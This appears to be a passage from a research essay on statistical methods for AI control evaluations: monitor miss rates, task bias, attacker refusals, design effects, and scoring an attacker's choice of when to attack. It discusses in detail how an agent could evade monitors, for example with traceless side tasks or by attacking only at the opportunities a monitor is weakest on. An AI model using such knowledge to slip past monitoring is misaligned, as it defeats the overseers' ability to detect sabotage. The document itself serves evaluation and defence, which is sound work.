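| A | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
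| B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 36.8% |
| C | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.8% | 22.6% |

On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 missed fewer attacks than Qwen in all three rows and with every other set of attacks in the study. On the cloud tasks, the A attacks were too easy to show a difference between the two monitors. GPT-5.4 did better on the B attacks and Qwen did better on the C attacks, so an evaluator's recommendation would have depended on whether they used only B or only C.

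The reversal could be due to chance, as the confidence intervals overlap in both rows. The comparison isn't quite fair to Qwen, because the researchers also used it while developing the attacks. This may explain some of GPT-5.4's lead on the software tasks, but it makes Qwen's better result against the C attacks more surprising. The table also leaves out the monitors' false alarm rates.

Another problem for the argument from conservativeness is that a test's severity depends on the monitor. GPT-5.4 caught almost all of the B attacks on the software tasks, while Qwen missed more than a third, its worst result in the study. An evaluator who claims that a test is more severe than reality therefore has to show it for the particular monitor being tested.

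Olmo and colleagues had more success with rankings. Their simulation and the real runs led to similar conclusions about which of five monitors gave the most protection. But the attacks in both came from the same attacker with the same instructions, so this is evidence that a ranking can carry over to a different environment, but not that it can carry over to different attacks.

OpenAI already uses difficult tests mainly for comparison, though of models rather than monitors. Some tests in the Astra system card use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and it gives older models' scores to show relative performance.

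Williams and colleagues checked how well comparisons on these tests had predicted what happened after release. For types of disallowed content whose frequency in use had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult tests predicted the direction of the change correctly in 54% of cases, barely better than chance. Replaying representative conversations predicted it correctly in 92%. A ranking of monitors might be more reliable than this, but checking it the same way would require a good number of real attacks.

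## How the choice of tasks biases the results

A monitor's miss rate against the same attack policy can vary widely between tasks. Griffin and colleagues found that OpenAI's former production monitor missed 20.8% of one policy's successful attacks on the cloud tasks but only 0.2% on the software tasks. They had developed the attacks using the cloud tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

When a suite contains several kinds of task, the average result depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of attacks on short tasks and 5% on long ones. Its overall miss rate is 33% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%) if four-fifths of the tasks are short, but 12% if only one-fifth are.

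This distortion, called task bias, can hide progress. Suppose evaluators tested the monitor on the second suite last year and published the 12%. This year's version misses 30% on short tasks and 3% on long ones, but the evaluators have switched to the first suite, where it misses about 25% overall. The monitor seems to have become twice as bad, although it improved on both kinds of task.

### How far the side task stands out

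Monitors seem to react more to an agent straying from its assigned work than to the harm it does. In one example from *Control OSWorld*, the side task was to create an email filter that deletes any message with "security alert" in its subject. When the user had asked for help with message filters, the transcript got a suspicion score of 42 to 45, depending on what the monitor could read. When the user had asked the agent to star every email in a folder, the same side task scored 72 to 75.

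Whether a 30-point gap matters depends on the threshold for flagging a transcript. A monitor that saw the attacker's actions, text and screenshots kept false alarms at 5% with a threshold of 15, and would have flagged both transcripts. At a threshold of 60, it would have flagged only the second. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

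Precise requests can also make attacks easier to catch. *Control OSWorld* takes its main tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer work in which most requests are narrow and exact, so almost anything extra the agent does clearly departs from the request. The researchers expect monitoring to be harder in real work, which is longer and vaguer and involves several programs at once. If they are right, their catch rates overstate how often monitors would catch attacks in real work.

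### Side tasks that leave little to see

METR lists several weaknesses in its own set of nine side tasks. One is that an attacker can do some of them with almost no visible work. For example, a reasoning model can count the odd numbers in a list of seven without using tools, then write just the answer to a file. If the monitor can't read the model's reasoning, that number is its only evidence of the side task.

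GPT-5's failures as a monitor tended to be on runs like these, and METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to catch them. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run on two more visible side tasks. One was a two-hour puzzle, and the other was to install and run a tool that looks for security weaknesses.

Side tasks that leave no trace limit the catch rate a monitor can reach. Suppose a third of the successful attacks in a suite look exactly like harmless runs, and the threshold is set to flag 5% of harmless runs. A perfect monitor would flag 5% of those attacks and all the others, for a catch rate of about 68%. A reader who didn't know the suite contained such attacks would blame the monitor for the 32% it missed.

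But leaving out such side tasks would ignore a real danger, since deliberate underperformance can be just as hard to see. METR therefore wants to measure two abilities separately. One is changing something in the environment without getting caught, although a perfect monitor should in principle always be able to detect the change. The other is doing a calculation without visible reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), which builds on METR's evaluation, includes physics and coding tasks that test whether monitors can still notice hidden goals that require a lot of reasoning.

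### Length and difficulty

METR found no convincing trend in how easily side tasks are caught as the length of the side task or the main task changes. A longer side task could be easier to catch because it takes more steps, and each step is evidence. A longer main task could make the side task harder to catch by giving the monitor more to read.

The lack of a trend is weak evidence that task length doesn't matter. Eight of METR's nine side tasks take a person three minutes or less, and the other is the two-hour puzzle, so any trend would depend on that puzzle. The lengths are also rough. METR timed people on only two of its 15 main and side tasks and estimated the rest, and it lists the longest main task as four hours in one place and eight in another. METR attributes the lack of a trend to the small, uniform set of tasks and to weak elicitation, since length might matter more for attackers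 with more complex strategies.

The difficulty of the side tasks also affects the miss rate when it covers only successful attacks. A side task that the attacker completes in 80% of runs then counts four times as much as one it completes in 20%, and one it never completes doesn't count at all. In Griffin and colleagues' experiments, the attackers failed in all of more than 200 attempts at one of the software side tasks, stealing a model's weights, so the miss rates on the software tasks provide no evidence about how well the monitor would catch such a theft. A more capable attacker might succeed at it, which would change the mix of side tasks counted in the miss rate even if the list of tasks stayed the same.

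*Control OSWorld* limits this problem by requiring that models, when openly asked to do a side task, complete it at least as often as they complete the main tasks. If an attacker then fails, the reason is more likely to be the need for secrecy or the burden of doing two tasks at once than the difficulty of the side task.

### How evaluators choose tasks

Evaluators' choices can raise or lower the miss rate. Olmo and colleagues selected pairs in which the main task and the side task overlapped. *Control OSWorld* used an AI agent to match side tasks to main tasks, with instructions to keep the attacker's work as close as possible to what the main task alone would require. Both choices should make attacks harder to spot.

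Other choices make attacks easier to spot. *Control OSWorld* accepts only side tasks harmful enough that a monitor should consistently flag them if it notices the intended outcome. For some pairs of main and side tasks, it also adds a sentence to the user's request. In one, the user mentions that the sales records are going to an audit, which makes inflating a figure clearly malicious.

Using clearly harmful side tasks makes the labels more reliable, because nobody can reasonably argue that the transcripts are harmless. It also removes borderline cases, where monitors probably do worse. METR found that monitors fairly often detected the unrelated behavior but didn't rate it as suspicious enough to flag. A suite of obviously harmful side tasks would produce fewer such failures than METR's, where several side tasks are innocuous in themselves.

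Practical requirements also affect which tasks end up in a test. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) used only 10 of the 26 task pairs in its SHADE-Arena catalog because the others failed its eligibility checks, which included whether both tasks had usable scores. The checks came before the runs, so the researchers could not have dropped pairs because they disliked the results.

Even a neutral requirement can bias the results. If software has to score the side task from the state of the environment, the side task must leave a trace there that the software can detect. This may exclude the kinds of sabotage that are hardest for a monitor to see.

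### When attackers refuse some tasks

The attacker can change the mix of tasks too. The table shows two invented attackers, each with 500 runs on inconspicuous side tasks and 500 on conspicuous ones. Both go uncaught in 30% of their attempts at inconspicuous tasks and 2% at conspicuous ones. The only difference is that the second attacker refuses 90% of the conspicuous tasks.

| | Attempts everything | Refuses most conspicuous tasks |
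|---|---|---|
| Inconspicuous tasks attempted | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, uncaught | 150 | 150 |
| Conspicuous tasks attempted | 500 | 50 |
| Of these, uncaught | 10 | 1 |
| Uncaught, as a share of attempts | 16% | 27% |
| Uncaught, as a share of all runs | 16% | 15% |

The second attacker looks much better at avoiding detection when only attempts are counted, although it is no better on either kind of task. The two attackers look nearly the same when all runs are counted, because the monitor would have caught almost all of the attacks that the second attacker refused to make.

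In METR's study, o3-pro's refusals were concentrated on particular side tasks. It almost always refused to install a software package with a known vulnerability or to run the tool that looks for security weaknesses. The GPT-5 monitor caught nearly every successful run of the second task. Counting only successful side tasks, as METR does in some of its results, excludes the refusals, but it also leaves o3-pro with fewer easily caught attacks than the other attackers, which may make it look stealthier than it is.

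The wording of the instructions also affects which tasks a model refuses. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 26 of the 81 side tasks in *Control OSWorld* when they were presented as ordinary user requests. When they were presented as hidden goals alongside a main task, it refused none, though a content filter stopped 3 of the 318 runs. Two evaluators who start with the same list of tasks could therefore end up with different mixes of tasks if they word the instructions differently.

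Some refusals are silent. With every set of attack instructions the researchers tried, GPT-5.4 did the main task and skipped the side task without mentioning it. An evaluator who counts only explicit refusals would record this as a failed attack. The researchers used the older GPT-5.2 instead, so the refusals affected which models they tested as well as which tasks counted.

### Making comparisons fairer

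The simplest remedy is to report results for each task, so that readers can calculate the average for any mix of tasks. Per-task results can also show differences that the average hides. In the study by Griffin and colleagues, one set of attacks had a miss rate of 22.7% on the cloud tasks overall, but the rate for individual side tasks ranged from 0% to 74%.

The drawback is that each task has few runs. The 74% miss rate on one side task came from 18 transcripts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 96%. Results by task also depend on the attack policy. On the same side task, the monitor caught every successful attack from three other policies, so the task isn't hard to monitor in itself.

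The choice of harmless runs matters too, because they determine the threshold. If the harmless runs come from short, routine jobs and the attacks from long, unusual ones, a monitor could score well by flagging anything long and unusual. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage detection, prevents this by using matched runs. Each agent did each of BashArena's 637 main tasks five times, once honestly and once with each of four side tasks. Because the main tasks are the same, they can't explain a difference in scores between the honest runs and the attacks.

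Matched runs can still differ in ways other than harm. The attacker has two jobs and the honest agent has one, so the attacker's transcript may be longer and contain more unrelated actions. A monitor that reacts to these differences would do well in the test but might raise many false alarms in real use, where users often ask for several things at once. Evaluators could check for this problem by adding harmless runs in which the user openly asks for a second, unrelated job.

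An evaluator can compare attackers fairly by excluding the same tasks for all of them. If the second attacker in the table had refused every conspicuous task, the evaluator could drop those tasks for both attackers, and both would score 30%, though this is nearly double the first attacker's score on the full suite. *Control OSWorld* excludes the same 27 pairs for every model from its main-task results, because completing the side task in those pairs makes the main task count as failed.

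When there are many models, excluding every task that any of them refuses can remove most of the suite. If each of ten models refuses its own random tenth of the tasks, only about 35% of the tasks are left (0.9 to the power of 10). In practice the refusals would overlap more, so more tasks would remain, but they would probably be the mildest ones. Similarly, METR compared monitors on only those transcripts that every monitor could read, which excluded the longest ones.

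Fixed weights let the evaluator keep all the tasks. If inconspicuous and conspicuous tasks each count for half of the score, regardless of how many of each an attacker attempts, both attackers in the table score 16%. The second attacker's score is less certain because half of it depends on only 50 attempts. If three of those 50 attempts had gone uncaught instead of one, the score would have been 18%. Fixed weights can't help if an attacker refuses every task of one kind.

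*Control OSWorld* compares how often models complete the side tasks openly and covertly. The researchers ran each of the 81 side tasks once as an ordinary request and weighted the result by the number of main tasks that shared that side task, so that the open and covert completion rates cover the same mix of side tasks.

The evaluators still chose that mix themselves, and estimating how a monitor would do in deployment requires weights from real use. If 30% of an agent's real jobs are short, and attacks are spread evenly over the jobs, the monitor from the start of this section would miss 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%, of attacks. Testing on the deployment's own tasks can help a lot, as it did when Olmo and colleagues simulated attacks on those tasks instead of relying on a different setting.

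But records of real use can supply only the main tasks. Olmo and colleagues also tried their simulator on records of Redwood Research's own work with AI agents. Those records contained no attempts at side tasks, so the researchers could check whether the simulated work looked realistic, but not whether the simulator gave the right success rate for attacks. Nobody has data on how often a misaligned agent would choose one harmful goal over another. And if a type of work is common in real use but missing from the suite, the evaluation has no result for it that could be given more weight.

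### Why 1,000 runs may be worth only 30

The choice of tasks also makes results less certain than the number of runs suggests. Suppose that a monitor misses 5% of attacks on 70% of tasks and 55% on the other 30%, which are harder to monitor, for an overall miss rate of 20%. An evaluator draws ten tasks at random and runs each one 100 times. If the draw includes one hard task, the measured miss rate will be about 10%, and if it includes five, about 30%. In about 30% of draws, the measured rate will differ from the true rate by about 10 percentage points or more.

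If the evaluator treats the 1,000 runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval around a miss rate of 20% is about 17.5% to 22.5%. This interval is correct for these ten tasks but much too narrow for tasks of this kind in general. Rerunning the same ten tasks will not show whether the evaluator drew too many hard ones.

The design effect, a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, measures how much information is lost this way. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as:

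design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of runs per task, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. ρ is 0 if all tasks are equally hard and 1 if runs on the same task always end the same way. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

In the example, the variance of the miss rate between tasks is 0.0525. The total variance of a single outcome is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so ρ is about 0.33. With 100 runs per task, the design effect is 33.5, so the 1,000 runs estimate the miss rate about as precisely as 30 independent runs would. The table shows the effect of spreading the same 1,000 runs over more tasks.

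| Tasks | Runs per task | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate 95% interval around 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 30 | ±14 points |
| 50 | 20 | 138 | ±7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 432 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Using ten times as many runs on the original ten tasks would raise the equivalent number of independent runs only from 29.9 to 30.4.

Real tasks can differ even more than these invented ones. In the software environments that Olmo and colleagues studied, the average attack success rate was 25.5%, with a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points between task pairs. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.66. At that ρ, 1,000 runs on ten such pairs would estimate the overall success rate about as precisely as 15 independent runs.

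Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage tripled after allowing for the shared passages. Miller also showed that if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score. More repeats can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

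Comparing two monitors on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty if the same tasks tend to be hard for both. A suite with too many hard tasks then raises both miss rates, and much of the error cancels out in the difference between them. By Miller's formula for such comparisons, taking the difference question by question halves the variance if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. An evaluator may therefore have enough tasks to tell which monitor is better on this type of work, but not enough to estimate either monitor's miss rate well.

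METR notes that its error bars don't directly account for the choice of side tasks. METR calculated them by repeatedly drawing random sets of runs from the ones it had, then recalculating the threshold and the uncaught rate for each set. This shows how much the result would vary with different runs of the same tasks. The uncertainty about side tasks in general is probably larger than METR's already wide error bars show.

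An evaluator can make the interval account for the choice of tasks by resampling whole tasks, each with all of its runs. In the example with ten tasks, some of the resampled sets would contain one hard task and others five, so the interval would be much wider. Olmo and colleagues resampled by main task but kept their ten environments fixed, so their intervals don't show how much the results might change in an eleventh environment.

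It isn't always clear which unit to resample. *Telling FIBS* pairs each of 637 main tasks with only four side tasks, giving 2,548 attack runs per agent. If the miss rate depends mostly on the side task, resampling the main tasks would make the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling the side tasks would reflect the uncertainty better, but four are too few for a reliable result.

*GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for the usual statistical corrections. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual confidence intervals can fail on small sets of grouped questions even after correction, and considers a Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly. METR's nine side tasks and SHADE-Arena's 17 main tasks are both far below 50.

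All of these methods treat the tasks as a random sample of the tasks that matter, but evaluators choose tasks for overlap, obvious harm or ease of scoring. If a suite contains no side task that leaves the environment unchanged, resampling cannot add one, so the interval will not reflect the omission.

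## Scoring the attacker's choice of when to act

An average over tasks, even a carefully weighted one, describes an attacker that attacks on every task because the evaluator told it to. A model with a harmful goal of its own could do most of its jobs honestly and attack only when it expected the monitor to miss the attack. Researchers call this choice of which opportunities to use "attack selection".

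Suppose an agent has ten opportunities to attack. The monitor misses 2% of attacks at eight of them, 20% at the ninth and 50% at the tenth. An evaluation that forces an attack at every opportunity gives an average miss rate of 8.6%. An agent that attacked only at the tenth would go undetected half the time, almost six times as often as the average suggests, even though its skill at hiding attacks and the monitor's skill at spotting them would be the same.

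*Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* reports that measured safety falls substantially when the attacker can choose when to act, but that these reductions are upper bounds on the effect.

The average understates the risk only if the model can tell good opportunities from bad ones. A model that chose at random would average 8.6%, and one with mistaken ideas about the monitor could do worse. Evaluators therefore need to score how well the model chooses when to act.

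### From random choice to perfect choice

The example has two natural reference points: 8.6% for random choice and 50% for perfect choice. An evaluator can estimate both by forcing many attacks at each opportunity. (If some attacks fail, the uncaught rate is the better figure, since a missed attack that achieves nothing is no use to the attacker.) The evaluator then lets the attacker decline, records which opportunities it uses, and averages the rates for those. The selection score is the share of the gap between random and perfect choice that the attacker achieves:

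selection score = (achieved − random) / (perfect − random)

If the attacker's picks average 20%, its score is (20 − 8.6) / (50 − 8.6), or about 0.28. Random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1. An attacker that always picked one of the eight worst opportunities would score about −0.16.

Attackers that choose very differently can get the same score. One that always chooses the ninth opportunity would get 0.28, and so would one that chooses the tenth three times in eight and one of the eight worst the rest of the time. Only the second ever finds the monitor's weakest point, so the choices are worth reporting along with the score.

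The two bounds are worth reporting alongside the score. In another suite, random choice might give 18% and perfect choice 22%. Picks averaging 20% would then score 0.5, even though choosing well hardly matters in that suite. The gap between the bounds is the most an attacker could gain over random choice, and the score is the fraction of that gain it achieved.

Scores of this form are common in other research. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) uses one, the prediction rejection ratio, to measure how well a model's uncertainty identifies sentences that are hard to translate or transcribe. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) gives the usual reason for rescaling between random and perfect ranking, which is that the raw figures depend on the dataset and the model.

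In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) applied the same formula to agents that work through a command line. They collected 32 attempts at each task by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and asked several models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. On one benchmark, a random pick succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect pick would have succeeded 85% of the time. Picks by the much stronger GLM-5.2 succeeded 64.6% of the time, closing 53% of the gap between random and perfect picks. Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, closed 28% of the gap.

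Those models were judging finished attempts, whose outcome was already fixed, but an attacker has to choose before it acts, when the outcome still depends partly on luck. If the agent in the example attacked at all ten opportunities, at least one attack would go unflagged about 66% of the time, so an attacker that could foresee every verdict would succeed that often. An attacker that knew only the odds could succeed at most 50% of the time. If an evaluator used 66% as the upper bound, even an attacker that always made the best choice given the odds would score only 0.72.

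*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) similarly divides a model's shortfall from perfect selection into several parts, including errors in ranking cases and noise that no model could predict. A selection score should penalize an attacker only for ranking errors, so the upper bound should come from miss rates over many runs, not from the luckiest single outcomes.

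### How many attempts, and what a flag costs

The upper bound also depends on how many attempts the attacker has to make. If it has to make two attempts at different opportunities, its best choice is the ninth and tenth, which average 35%. The table shows how the score for picks averaging 20% changes as the number of attempts rises.

| Attempts | Random choice | Perfect choice | Score for picks averaging 20% |
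|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 35% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 8.6% | 24% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 8.6% | impossible |

With ten attempts, the attacker has nothing left to choose, so the score is meaningless. A score of 0.74 with three attempts therefore doesn't show better judgment than 0.43 with two.

Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades as selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when it is unsure. They measure coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. For an attacker, coverage would be the share of opportunities it uses, and selective risk would be the share of its attacks that the monitor flags. Lower coverage usually brings lower selective risk, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

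Many papers report the area under the curve of risk against coverage. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), this area estimates the expected quality of the model when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. The area is a poor summary of an attacker that might act on one job in a thousand, because nearly all of it comes from much higher coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) instead reports how much of the perfect ranking's benefit a method achieves up to a stated rejection rate. Control evaluators could similarly report the selection score for one attempt, two attempts and so on.

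When the attacker can choose how many attacks to make, its best strategy depends on what happens after a flag. If flags have no consequences, the attacker has no reason to be selective. Attacking at all ten opportunities gives it a 66% chance of at least one unflagged attack, compared with 50% for attacking only at the best one. If the first flag gets the agent shut down, attacking at every opportunity is a very bad strategy, because the monitor is almost certain to flag at least one of the ten attacks.

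Chow's rule is a classic result on when a model should decline to predict. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes it as predicting only when confidence is high enough. The best cutoff depends on how bad a wrong prediction is compared with declining. For an attacker, suppose an unflagged attack is worth 1 and a flagged attack is worth −c. Attacking then has a positive expected value only if the chance of going unflagged is above c / (1 + c). The table applies this cutoff to the ten opportunities.

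| Cost of a flag | An attack pays if the miss rate is above | Opportunities worth using | Expected total from those | Expected total from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 | 0.25 | −3.71 |
| 2 | 67% | 0 | 0 | −17.42 |

"Perfect choice" can thus mean anything from always attacking to never attacking. In the last row, a perfect attacker would never attack, and an evaluator who looked only at its behavior might mistake it for a harmless model. Nobody knows how strongly a real misaligned model would want to avoid being flagged, so the evaluator has to assume a penalty for being flagged, state it, and preferably try several. Rabanser and Papernot note that their bound weights all mistakes equally and would have to change if some mistakes were worse than others.

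### Ranking opportunities and knowing the odds

An attacker that has to choose one opportunity to attack needs to know which is best, not whether its chance there is 50% or 90%. An attacker that can also choose not to attack needs a realistic estimate of its chances. The first ability is ranking and the second is calibration, and an attacker can have one without the other. An evaluator can test both by asking the attacker for the probability that each attack would go unflagged, then comparing the answers with the results of forced attacks.

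AUROC measures the ranking, in this case how reliably the attacker gave unflagged attacks higher probabilities than flagged ones. The Brier score is affected by calibration. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tests agents' judgments about whether they can complete a task, gives it as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

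Here, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the attack went unflagged and 0 if the monitor flagged it. A lower score is better. The next table compares three invented attackers on the ten opportunities, with each score averaged over many runs. The first attacker states the true probability each time, the second overestimates it by 40 percentage points, and the third always states 8.6%.

| Attacker | AUROC | Brier score | Selection score, one attempt |
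|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.85 | 0.057 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 0.85 | 0.217 | 1 |
| Same answer every time | 0.50 | 0.079 | 0 |

The overconfident attacker has by far the worst Brier score, yet with one attempt it makes the best possible choice. The third has a fairly good Brier score and no idea where to attack. An evaluator who reported only the Brier score would rank the two the wrong way round. (The accurate attacker's AUROC is below 1 because luck also affects which attacks go unflagged.)

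Overconfidence does matter when a flag carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, an attack raises the expected score only if the chance of a miss is above 33%. The overconfident attacker believes this chance is at least 42% at every opportunity, so it attacks at all ten and is flagged about nine times on average. The accurate attacker attacks once. The third never attacks and scores much better than the overconfident one.

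The Brier score combines the two abilities, as *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) points out, so a better score can come from more realistic probabilities, better ranking, or both. The third attacker's 0.079 is a useful baseline, since anyone who knows the average can match it. Recent models don't always beat such a baseline. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judged whether hypotheses had support. Their AUROCs were 0.737 and 0.752, but neither model's Brier score was significantly better than that of a forecaster who knew only the base rate.

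Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Subtracting 40 points from each of the overconfident attacker's estimates would make it accurate. No such adjustment helps the third attacker, because its estimates are all the same. Rabanser and Papernot show more generally that rescaling a model's confidence without changing the order doesn't change which cases it selects at any given coverage. Evaluators should therefore be wary of treating overconfidence as a lasting protection, because an attacker that ranks well might need only a little feedback to correct its estimates.

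### Whether models can predict their own success

Most of the evidence on how well models can choose when to act comes from ordinary tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems before trying it. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models generally did not rank them better, although the Claude models showed signs of improving.

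In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract or none would break even on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after seeing its failures. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half the time, and it earned more than GPT-4.1.

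Sonnet's ranking of the problems had not improved. It made more money mostly by accepting fewer contracts, which supports the worry that feedback can quickly make an overconfident model more selective. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

Later studies of longer tasks found overconfidence too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of each of three models predict whether that model would succeed on 100 difficult software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's predictions before the work began averaged 99%, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. The three models' advance predictions had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.50 is no better than chance. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval of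 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

Kaddour and colleagues also had the predictor look for bugs in the finished work before giving an estimate. This made GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates more realistic but no better at separating successes from failures, because they fell by 11 percentage points for successes and 12 for failures. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, as would be expected if its judgment had improved, though the difference could be due to chance.

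Stronger models seem to predict their own success more accurately, at least in the comparison by Suvarna and colleagues. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark, compared with 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. However, *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a November study of agents that act through a body, found that eight models generally predicted near-complete success before they began and still overestimated their results at the end.

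An evaluator who asks an attacker only for its probability of success might underestimate how well it could choose when to act. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated themselves in several ways. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted mistakes better than ratings of confidence did. Using the best rating for each model raised the AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. The models gave these ratings after answering, so the gain may be different for a model deciding whether to start. The selection score avoids some of this underestimation because it uses the attacker's actual choices.

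None of these studies had a model predict a monitor's verdict. To choose well, an attacker has to judge whether it can do the side task and whether the monitor will notice. It might be much worse at the second judgment, since it may never learn which attacks the monitor would have flagged, or better if the monitor is a related model with similar judgment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found that calibration carried over from one domain to another but ranking ability did not, so ranking programming tasks well is weak evidence that a model can rank opportunities to attack. Barkan and colleagues suggested repeating their experiments on tasks from control evaluations, which would measure this directly.

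### Picking the worst task afterwards

To estimate the result of perfect choice, an evaluator has to find the opportunity with the highest miss rate. The obvious method is to look through the results and take the highest one, but some tasks will look bad by luck. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks, the monitor's true miss rate is 5% on all of them, and the evaluator runs each one 10 times. The chance that a particular task shows at least two misses, or 20%, is:

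1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.086

The chance that at least one of the 20 tasks does so is 1 − (1 − 0.086)²⁰, or about 83.5%. On average, the worst-looking task shows a miss rate of about 21%.

Every attacker averages 5% success on these tasks, whichever ones it picks. The evaluator would nevertheless conclude that a selective attacker could succeed four times as often as an indiscriminate one. Every attacker would also get a selection score of about 0, because its average is at the bottom of a scale from 5% to 21%, and would wrongly look like a poor judge of opportunities.

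Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it is worst when many candidates are close together. The error grows with the number of tasks, and with 100 tasks instead of 20, at least one would show a miss rate of 30% or more in about 69% of evaluations. More runs per task reduce the error. With 100 runs for each of the 20 tasks, the highest observed miss rate would average about 9%. The error can also be small when there are few candidates. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) selected the best of three simple rules on the same data used to score them and found an average bias of 0.011.

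To correct for this, the evaluator can split each task's 10 runs at random into two sets of five, find the worst task in the first set, and report that task's miss rate in the second. Luck in the first set has no effect on the second, so in the example the reported rate will average the true 5%. The evaluator can then swap the two sets, repeat the calculation and average the results, which wastes less data. Repeating this over many random splits makes the result steadier.

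Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show how much difference this makes with real models. They put meaningless text in front of exam questions and measured how far accuracy fell on the worst-affected tenth. For GPT-5.5 on one benchmark, accuracy fell 20.6 percentage points when they used the same answers to pick those questions and to measure the fall, but 12.0 points when they used separate answers. The effect was real, but luck had inflated the first figure.

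Splitting the runs leaves fewer in each half, so the evaluator may choose the wrong task and the final estimate is less precise. In the example with ten opportunities, suppose the evaluator forces 10 attacks at each and splits them in half. The first half points to an opportunity other than the tenth about one time in five, and the measured rate averages about 43% instead of the true 50%. Taking the highest rate in all the data would give a closer estimate, about 51%, because the tenth opportunity's rate is far enough above the others that luck seldom changes which one comes out highest.

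Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found the same pattern in simulated experiments. The uncorrected estimate worked best when the differences between options were large, and splitting with swapped halves worked best when they were small. A control evaluator won't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to report both estimates. On average, the uncorrected estimate is never too low and the split estimate is never too high, so the true result of perfect choice lies between their averages. In the two examples, those ranges are 5% to 21% and 43% to 51%.

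Another approach, which Zrnic and Fithian describe before offering a more precise one, is to keep all the data and widen the confidence intervals. With 20 tasks, the evaluator calculates a 99.75% interval for each instead of a 95% one, so that all 20 intervals contain the true miss rates at least 95% of the time. For a task with two misses in 10 runs, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 71%. This includes the true rate of 5%, but it is so wide that 10 runs establish little about any one task.

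Griffin and colleagues found a 74% miss rate on one side task. This was the highest of several rates, so it probably somewhat overstates the true one. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap between it and the average for that set of attacks, because even the bottom of its 95% interval was more than twice that average. An attacker that could recognize that side task as a good opportunity would have had a much better chance of going undetected than the average suggests.

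## What the measurements can show about safety

A developer may report that its monitor caught every test attack. Working out what that result means for real use takes several steps, and only the first is statistical.

### From no misses to an upper bound

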